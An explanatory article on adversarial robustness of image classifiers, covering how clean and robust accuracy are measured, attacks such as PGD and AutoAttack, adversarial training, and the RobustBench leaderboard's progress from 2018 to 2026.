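# The slow growth of robust accuracy on image benchmarks compared with clean accuracy

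## How clean accuracy and robust accuracy are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers usually judge it by its clean accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly on a benchmark. A benchmark is a public set of labelled pictures that the classifier was not trained on. For classifiers that have to withstand tampering, researchers also measure robust accuracy, the share of the same pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has slightly altered each one. Robust accuracy has grown much more slowly than clean accuracy. On the benchmark CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifiers now label nearly every unaltered test picture correctly, while the best defended ones label about 74% correctly under attack.

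Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. There are ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 1,000 test pictures in each. ImageNet, the other relevant benchmark, is much larger. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs that serve as the test set. Classifiers usually process the photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

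### Adversarial examples

Interest in attacked pictures began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make an ordinary neural network mislabel it. For every picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

Random noise lowers accuracy far less than changes chosen to cause errors. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, which they found by search, reduced accuracy to 0%.

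The search for adversarial examples was slow at first, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced it to a single step. A classifier's loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The effects of these changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, they shift the output by ε·m·n, so the same ε has a larger effect on pictures with more pixels.

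Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore very small changes to an image. Digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. The maximum changes allowed in current tests are several times larger than this, though still small.

### The two scores

Let f be the classifier and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the test pictures with their correct labels. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

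clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

Here δ is the change to the picture, one number per pixel value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those numbers, ignoring sign. The altered picture's pixel values must also stay between black and full brightness. The minimum makes the score a worst case, so a picture counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change.

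The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture at once. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues say in *RobustBench* that researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same for every picture within them.

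If a classifier correctly labels nine of ten unmodified test images, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attacker can then make it mislabel four of those nine with changes within the allowed budget, five remain correct and its robust accuracy is 50%. The image it mislabeled at the start still counts as wrong because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

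The definition does not specify what the attacker knows, so researchers state this in a threat model, along with the changes the attacker may make to an image. Croce and colleagues assume a "white-box" attacker, who has the complete network, including its weights. A "black-box" attacker can only submit images and see the network's answers.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every δ, so an algorithm searches for one that makes the model misclassify the image. The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the settings below, which are typical for CIFAR-10.

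1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget. A red value of 120 might start at 123.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The red value goes to 125.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the "projection". Two steps later the red value would reach 129, and the projection returns it to 128.
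5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in all, and check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and α for the step size, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard test. They worried that it might get stuck, since the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures and found that the runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

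Measured robust accuracy depends a good deal on the strength of the attack. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but it scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy also depends on how much the attacker knows about the network. When they computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, it scored 64.2%.

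### Training against the attack

The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training pictures and then teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. Each training step runs PGD on a fresh batch of pictures against the current network, then updates the weights using the results. Danskin's theorem justifies this method of descent for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet its conditions, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

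The adversarial images used in training have to be newly generated and come from a strong attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean images and images from a one-step attack, with some success on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues trained only against the one-step attack with larger perturbations, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images it produces and had no robustness against the multi-step PGD attack.

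A widely used variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from a piece of bookkeeping. Every picture that a classifier loses under attack is either wrong already or right but too close to the decision boundary, the surface in picture-space where the label switches. So

robust error = clean error + boundary error

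and in the ten-picture example that is 50% = 10% + 40%. The TRADES loss gives each kind of error its own term:

L( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

In this formula, f(x) stands for the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. The accuracy term, L, is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The stability term, D, measures how much the probabilities change when the attacker alters the picture, and minimising it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ and left the choice of D partly open. Later work, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), generally writes the weight as β and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, for D.

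The weight β controls the trade-off between the two goals. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under PGD rose from about 27% to 51%, while clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. The stability term doesn't use the label y, so methods that train on extra data can apply it to unlabelled images.

All this takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measured it in forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run of the network on a batch. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about 3. A training step with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss adds up as follows:

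| Part of one adversarial training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps, each a forward pass plus a cheaper backward pass to the pixels only | 20 |
| A run on the clean pictures, which the attack uses for comparison | 1 |
| Runs on the clean and the attacked pictures for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| A backward pass to the weights, through both sets of pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

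Twenty-seven against three makes each step about nine times as costly. Almost all of the difference comes from the attack.

### AutoAttack

For some years each research group tested its own defence with its own version of PGD, which made results hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to two weaknesses in PGD. First, the user must choose a fixed step size, and a poor choice makes the attack weak. Second, the gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, can round to zero when a network's raw class scores are so large that the probability of its chosen label rounds to 1. PGD then has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant can therefore make PGD fail completely without changing any of the network's decisions.

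Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every network.

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points among its 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best picture so far.
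- **APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss** uses the same search with another objective. The plain form of this loss takes the gap between the raw score of the correct class and the best rival score, and divides it by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. Rescaling the scores cancels out. AutoAttack aims this attack at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label, where PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. It too tries nine target classes.
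- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes, reads the network's output scores, keeps whatever helps, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Changing only the attack's objective can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy had 79.67% robust accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% with the ratio loss.

A picture counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group released, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the separate attacks, in the order above. The combined score was lower, at 44.04%, because the attacks succeeded on slightly different pictures. Mądry's conjecture about PGD was fairly accurate for this network, whose earlier reported score was 47.04%, but much less accurate for defences that disturb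 the gradients. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible.

### RobustBench and the upper bound

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit a classifier only if it meets three conditions. Its gradients with respect to the input image must generally be non-zero, which excludes networks that, for example, round their inputs coarsely. It must always give the same output for the same image, which excludes random components. It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. They argue that defences that break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. RobustBench's project description exempts defences with provable guarantees from this criticism.

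The conditions exclude some defences, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores for one family of defences to doubtful scores for all of them. Each entry also needs a public paper, and its authors must share the trained weights so that the maintainers can rerun the test. The maintainers mark entries without weights as unverified and note which classifiers were trained on extra data, since that clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy.

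Two columns of the leaderboard deal with the limits of AutoAttack. One marks AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable, which are those that Square Attack lowers by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should rarely succeed where the gradient-based attacks fail, and when it does, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The other column gives the "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest, and therefore most accurate, score that AutoAttack or any outside evaluation has produced. RobustBench invites outside evaluations, including adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence.

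RobustBench ranks models by the best known estimate of their robust accuracy, which can be lower than their AutoAttack score. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 entry with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, ranked second because a stronger attack had reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

That correction could only lower the score. A successful attack produces an altered picture that anyone can check, but a failed attack may have missed a bad δ. Even if only whole levels are allowed, a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 settings for each of its 3,072 values, or around 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions, which is too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact score is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. In the earlier example, five of the ten pictures counted as failures, including the one that was wrong from the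 start. If somebody finds a bad δ for a sixth, the score drops from 50% to 40% although the classifier hasn't changed.

Certified accuracy counts only images for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed change can cause a misclassification, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and often a very loose one. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two nearly meet for one small network on RobustBench that was trained to be provably robust, which scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% by proof, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

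## The leaderboard record from 2018 to 2026

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 65.87% in October 2020. By 2024 it had reached 73.71%, and it has not changed since. In April 2026 the board listed 98 defended classifiers, all evaluated at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or very slightly less. AutoAttack dates only from 2020, but RobustBench's scores for older networks come from running it on their released weights, so early and late entries have been evaluated with the same basic test.

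### The CIFAR-10 record year by year

The series starts with Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network. Carmon and colleagues raised the record to 59.53% in 2019 by also training on unlabelled images from outside CIFAR-10. In October 2020 Gowal and colleagues combined outside images with a much larger network and reached 65.87%. In March 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues added less than a percentage point with a network of the same design. No paper from 2022 beat that result, though Huang and colleagues came close that December. Peng and colleagues held the record at the end of 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues took it in 2024.

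| Year | Best entry of the year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | Carmon | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | Outside images |
| 2020 | Gowal | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images |
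| 2022 | Huang (no record) | 65.79% | 91.58% | WideResNet-A4 | Outside images |
| 2023 | Peng | 71.07% | 93.27% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |
| 2025–26 | No entries | | | | |

In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is how many layers the network has and the second is how many times wider they are than in the basic design. A 2024 copy of the leaderboard, which the security researcher Carlini used as a test question for language models, has an "extra data" column that counts only outside images. Synthetic images appear in a note beside the entry, so a network trained on 300 million of them is still listed as having used no extra data.

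The table leaves out MeanSparse, the 2024 entry that ranks second because a stronger attack lowered its score of 75.28%.

Between the spring of 2018 and October 2020, the record rose 21.8 percentage points, or about nine a year. From then until the summer of 2024 it rose 7.8, or about two a year. Counting from 2017, when Mądry's paper first appeared, lowers the early pace to between six and seven points a year, and using MeanSparse's uncorrected score raises the later gain to 9.4 points, but growth still slows in either case.

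A score has less room to rise as it approaches 100%, so it also helps to track the share of images that the best network still gets wrong under attack. That share fell from 56.0% to 34.1% in the first period, a relative reduction of about 18% a year, and from 34.1% to 26.3% in the second, or about 7% a year. The slowdown is smaller on this measure, but still large.

From October 2020 to the end of 2022, the record rose by only 0.7 points. In February 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* added four points, and by the summer of 2024 the record was seven points above its 2021 level. This later burst averaged roughly five points a year, more than half the early pace.

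### Training methods, data and network size

The leaderboard contains enough similar networks to roughly separate the effects of better training methods, more data and larger networks. The most useful series covers WideResNet-34-10 networks trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Mądry and colleagues used this network design.

| Year | Best WideResNet-34-10 without additional images |
|---|---|
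| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 56.17% |
| 2021 | 56.94% |
| 2022 | 58.04% |
| 2023 | No entry |
| 2024 | 57.30% |

The 2019 score came from TRADES, the training loss with separate terms for accuracy and stability, and the 2020 score came from a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. With the network and data fixed, better training methods raised the score by twelve points in the first two years and by less than two in the next four. Allowing larger networks hardly changes this, since the best score among all entries without additional images rose only from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% in 2024.

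Gowal's group trained the same WideResNet-70-16 design with and without additional outside images and scored 65.87% and 57.14%, respectively. The outside images therefore account for 8.7 points of the early gain of 21.8 points. The remaining gain of about 13 points, from Mądry's 44.04% to Gowal's 57.14%, came from better training and a larger network.

Several groups have trained the same network designs on different amounts of data and published the results, which allows a wider comparison. The PreActResNet-18 in the table below is a small, 18-layer network.

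| Additional training images | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | – | – | 57.14% |
| Outside images (2020) | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million synthetic, newer generator (2023) | – | 67.31% | – |
| 50 million synthetic, newer generator (2023) | – | – | 70.69% |

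Trained with 100 million synthetic images, the small PreActResNet-18 reaches 58.50% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained without any. When both models use 100 million synthetic images, the larger one is still 7.6 points more accurate, and the gap is nearly as large with one million.

Larger networks improve robust accuracy less when the training set is small. A 2022 paper, *LAS-AT*, trained a WideResNet-34-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 on the plain CIFAR-10 training set, and the larger network was only 1.35 points better. With outside or synthetic images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 added about three points in both 2020 and 2021. These comparisons span different papers and training settings, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but the pattern is consistent. By 2020, the main limit on the networks' robust accuracy was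 having only 50,000 real training images.

Recent changes to the loss and the architecture have raised robust accuracy much less. With the same WideResNet-28-10 and the same number of synthetic images, a loss function from 2024 raised it from 67.31% to 67.73%. Peng's modified architecture beat the standard WideResNet-70-16 by 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images.

### The role of image generators

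The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise from images. To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For adversarial training, researchers generate millions of labelled images in advance, mix them with the real ones and apply the usual attacks to both during training.

Training on generated images ended a period of slow progress, according to Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They write that new loss functions and architectures had not addressed the shortage of data, and robust accuracy stagnated. The turning point was a 2021 paper in which Gowal and colleagues trained on images from a diffusion model. *Better Diffusion Models* then did the same with a better generator.

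The dates fit this account. Ho, Jain and Abbeel published the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) in 2020, and robust classifiers trained on its images entered the leaderboard with papers from 2021. Karras and colleagues published the Elucidating Diffusion Model (EDM) in 2022, and *Better Diffusion Models* used it in February 2023. Both models were general advances in generating realistic images, and robustness researchers adopted them within about a year.

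The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million DDPM images reached 66.10% robust accuracy. With 50 million EDM images, the same architecture reached 70.69%, and its clean accuracy rose from 88.74% to 93.25%. For the WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 3.9 points with a fifth as many images, also from EDM. The change of generator probably does not account for the whole gain, because the training settings also changed between the papers.

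Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained one network design, a vision transformer, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures generated by EDM, and kept the other settings the same. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. To save computation, they measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which gives somewhat higher scores than AutoAttack.

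| Generated share of the training pictures | Robust accuracy (PGD, 40 steps) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.85% | 77.16% |
| 20% | 66.73% | 91.28% |
| 50% | 71.29% | 93.28% |
| 80% | 73.52% | 94.17% |
| 90% | 73.77% | 94.40% |
| 100% | 73.56% | 94.41% |

Robust accuracy was about 17 points higher for the network trained only on generated images than for the one trained only on real images, although the generator had also been trained on CIFAR-10. There were 50 million generated images and only 50,000 real ones, so the network trained on generated images had far fewer chances to memorise individual examples. Wu and colleagues point out that transformers overfit small training sets more easily than other designs. The benefit is therefore probably smaller for a WideResNet.

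The later leaderboard gain of 7.8 points can be broken down like the early one. Replacing outside images with EDM-generated ones and updating the training settings added 4.8 points, raising the WideResNet-70-16 from 65.87% to 70.69%. Peng's architecture added 0.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues added the last 2.6 with a larger network and six times as many synthetic images, guided by scaling laws they had fitted. The ten highest entries on the CIFAR-10 board all rely on synthetic images. Progress in image generation has therefore raised the record more since 2020 than new ideas about defence have.

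### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 board uses the same budget as the CIFAR-10 board. The table shows each year's best entry from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board and from the ImageNet list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Year | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
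|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28.42% (59.23%) | 29.22% (62.56%) |
| 2020 | 36.88% (69.15%) | 38.14% (68.46%) |
| 2021 | 34.64% (63.56%) | No entry |
| 2022 | 35.08% (70.76%) | 47.60% (73.76%) |
| 2023 | 42.66% (75.22%) | 59.68% (78.62%) |
| 2024 | 42.25% (75.13%) | 58.92% (78.80%) |

CIFAR-100 has followed much the same course as CIFAR-10. Its record did not change from October 2020 until *Better Diffusion Models* raised it by almost six points in 2023. Extra data also had a similar effect. A WideResNet-70-16 scored 30.03% without additional images, 34.64% with one million synthetic images, 36.88% with outside images and 42.66% with 50 million images from the newer generator. MeanSparse reached 44.78% under AutoAttack in 2024, but a stronger attack reduced this to 42.25%, so the 2023 record stands.

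ImageNet's record rose faster and for longer. It doubled from 29.22% in October 2019 to 59.56% in February 2023, a gain of about nine points a year. The early leaders were ResNets, and the 2022 and 2023 leaders were transformers. By the leaderboard's own labels, additional data played a much smaller part than on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and ordinary classifiers, reports that 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries used no additional data. This fits the idea that CIFAR-10 had too few training images, since ImageNet's training set is about 25 times as large.

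Network size still mattered on ImageNet. In one 2023 paper, four sizes of the same design, ConvNeXt, scored 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70% from smallest to largest. The last increase in size helped least.

The ImageNet record hardly rose after February 2023. The current record of 59.68%, from a December 2023 paper, is 0.12 percentage points above the previous one. RobustBench tests ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images, so the difference is six images. MeanSparse again had a higher AutoAttack score, 62.12%, but again fell below the record on re-testing, to 58.92%.

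The halt on this board is misleading, however, because the board omits *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), which reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, more than eleven points above the board's best entry.

### How MeanSparse alters a trained network

*MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, is unusual among the top entries because it involves no new adversarial training. It takes a network that others have trained and adds a small operation next to its activation functions, the nonlinear functions a network applies to its internal values.

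A network's internal values come in channels, each of which responds to some feature of the picture. For each channel, the method first computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its values over the training pictures. It then applies this rule to every value a in the channel:

new value = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise a

The number α sets the width of the band around the mean. If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and α is 0.25, every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, while a value of 0.7 stays unchanged.

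MeanSparse is based on the idea that small variations around the mean contribute little to correct classification but are very useful to an attacker. An attack's many small pixel changes produce many small shifts inside the network, and the rule removes those that stay within the band. If α is too large, it also removes information that the network needs. The best MeanSparse entry lost little clean accuracy, scoring 93.60% compared with 93.68% for Bartoldson's original network.

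In June 2024 *MeanSparse* reported raising the AutoAttack score of Peng's network from 71.07% to 72.08%. The method raised the score of Bartoldson's network from 73.71% to 75.28%.

However, the output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero. An attack that follows gradients gets no signal from those values, even where a larger change would push them out of the band. When RobustBench used an approximate gradient instead, the scores fell to 73.10% for the version built on Bartoldson's network and 68.94% for the one built on Peng's. Both are lower than the scores of the unmodified networks, so on present evidence MeanSparse has not advanced the record.

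In July 2026 Bunzel still cited the higher figure, naming MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, because *VanillaBench* takes its scores from the board's AutoAttack column.

### Results after 2024

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published a higher CIFAR-10 score than Bartoldson's, but it does not appear on the leaderboard. They had noticed that transformers led the ImageNet board while WideResNets led on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they suspected that transformers just needed more images. So they trained vision transformers with the TRADES loss on the 50 million EDM images from *Better Diffusion Models*. The table below gives training length in epochs, the standard unit.

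| Vision transformer | Epochs | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 71.31% | 94.35% |
| Large | 2,000 | 72.17% | 94.75% |
| Base | 6,000 | 72.52% | 94.92% |
| Large | 10,000 | 74.97% | 95.76% |

The base network has about a third as many parameters as a WideResNet-70-16, which scored 70.69% with the same pictures. Its clean accuracy depended on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. With the optimiser that researchers normally use for WideResNets, the base transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, which may help explain why earlier attempts with transformers did poorly.

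The best score, 74.97%, is 1.3 points above the board's record, and the network's clean accuracy is two points higher than that of Bartoldson's network. On CIFAR-100 the same approach reached 44.07%, compared with the board's 42.66%. These gains came from a different architecture and longer training, with no improvement in the generator. RobustBench's maintainers have not re-tested the network, but it is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and the scores of such networks on the board have rarely dropped by more than a tenth of a point after AutoAttack.

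A higher number followed in September 2026, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for a network never trained on attacked pictures. Its units are small rotating vectors, or oscillators, that each pull their neighbours towards a common state. If an attack disturbs a few, the others may pull them back. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered version of a picture from another.

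The oscillators alone gave 64.98%, and the prediction stage added the other 11.65 points, though it gave an ordinary ResNet almost no robustness. The result is also sensitive to the model's settings. When Habibi and colleagues moved from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell sharply.

This score does not belong in the same series as the others, because the oscillators start in random positions and the network can therefore give different answers to the same picture. RobustBench does not admit such networks. Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which averages the gradient over 20 random starts, and they present the leaderboard's scores only as context. They ran several checks for hidden gradients, including attacks that use no gradients at all. Caution is still warranted, because an earlier defence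 based on a stable dynamical system lost seven points on RobustBench when it was attacked with pictures prepared on a different network.

### Plateau or abandoned leaderboard

A record cannot rise if nobody submits anything. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. The CIFAR-10 entries had already become less frequent by then:

| Year of publication | Entries on the CIFAR-10 board |
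|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 18 |
| 2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 23 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 0 |
| 2026 (to July) | 0 |

The maintainers have not formally closed the project. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the repository as still open, with its last code change on 31 March 2025. But strong results are clearly missing from the leaderboard, on ImageNet since 2024 and on CIFAR-10 since 2025, and there may be others that nobody has submitted. The leaderboard has also always included only some of the published work; RobustBench's introduction counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness. The flat line after 2024 is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped.

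The evidence for a plateau is much stronger for the earlier years, when the leaderboard was receiving many entries. Forty of its CIFAR-10 entries date from 2021 and 2022, and together they raised the record by 0.7 points. For a fixed network without additional images, scores have barely improved since 2020. Many groups kept trying to raise the score, but they mostly failed until better synthetic images became available.

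Rising compute requirements may connect the two explanations. The 2024 record needed 300 million synthetic images and the 2025 result needed 10,000 epochs of training, and few university groups can afford that much compute. When each new record requires a much larger training run, a leaderboard will probably attract fewer entries, even if further gains are possible.

"Plateau" fairly describes the record since about 2020 of training methods that use only CIFAR-10's own images. It is too strong for robust accuracy as a whole, which rose by seven points in 2023 and 2024, and by about another point in 2025 if Wu and colleagues' score holds up. The leaderboard has no entries from the period in which AI systems began to do substantial research, so it offers no evidence of how far they could raise the score.

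## Re-testing the claimed gains with stronger attacks

A classifier can have high robust accuracy because it is hard to fool or only because the attack was too weak. Since 2018, several groups have therefore re-tested published defences with stronger attacks. Many of the defences lost most or all of their claimed robustness, while networks with ordinary adversarial training usually lost a few percentage points of robust accuracy.

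### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence spoils the gradient that PGD follows without making the network harder to fool. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten before it classifies the picture. Raising a red value from 121 to 123 has no effect, because both round to 120, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Raising it to 126 makes the rounded value jump to 130, and enough jumps like that can still change the label. The network would look robust under PGD even though adversarial examples still exist.

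*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can obscure the gradients that attacks use, and a way around each.

| Problem | Typical cause | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | Rounding, or numerical errors | Run the real network forwards, but use a smooth approximation of the faulty step when computing the gradient |
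| The gradient is random | Random changes to the picture or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes | A long optimisation loop that cleans the picture before classification | Rewrite the search so that it avoids differentiating through the loop |

The smooth approximation is called BPDA, for "backward pass differentiable approximation". In the rounding example, the attacker would compute the gradient as if the network did no rounding.

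A common sign of gradient masking is a weak attack beating a strong one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks succeed more often, the white-box attack isn't working properly. The same is true if an attack with one gradient step succeeds more often than one with many steps, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Another sign is accuracy that stays above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit, since such an attacker could replace the whole picture.

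### Audits of published defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They took the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and attacked each under the paper's own threat model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

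One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about the usual budget. In the same paper, adversarial images prepared on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, well below the result of the white-box attack, which suggested that the white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Mądry's network, which had no encoding, scored 47% in the same audit. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective because it weakened the attack used in training.

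The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry's, and the other had originally claimed much lower robust accuracy, about 16% at half the usual perturbation budget.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences published with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, avoiding any two based on the same idea. They reported every result, and their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Because they chose the sample deliberately, it can't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they picked the papers before knowing which defences would fail.

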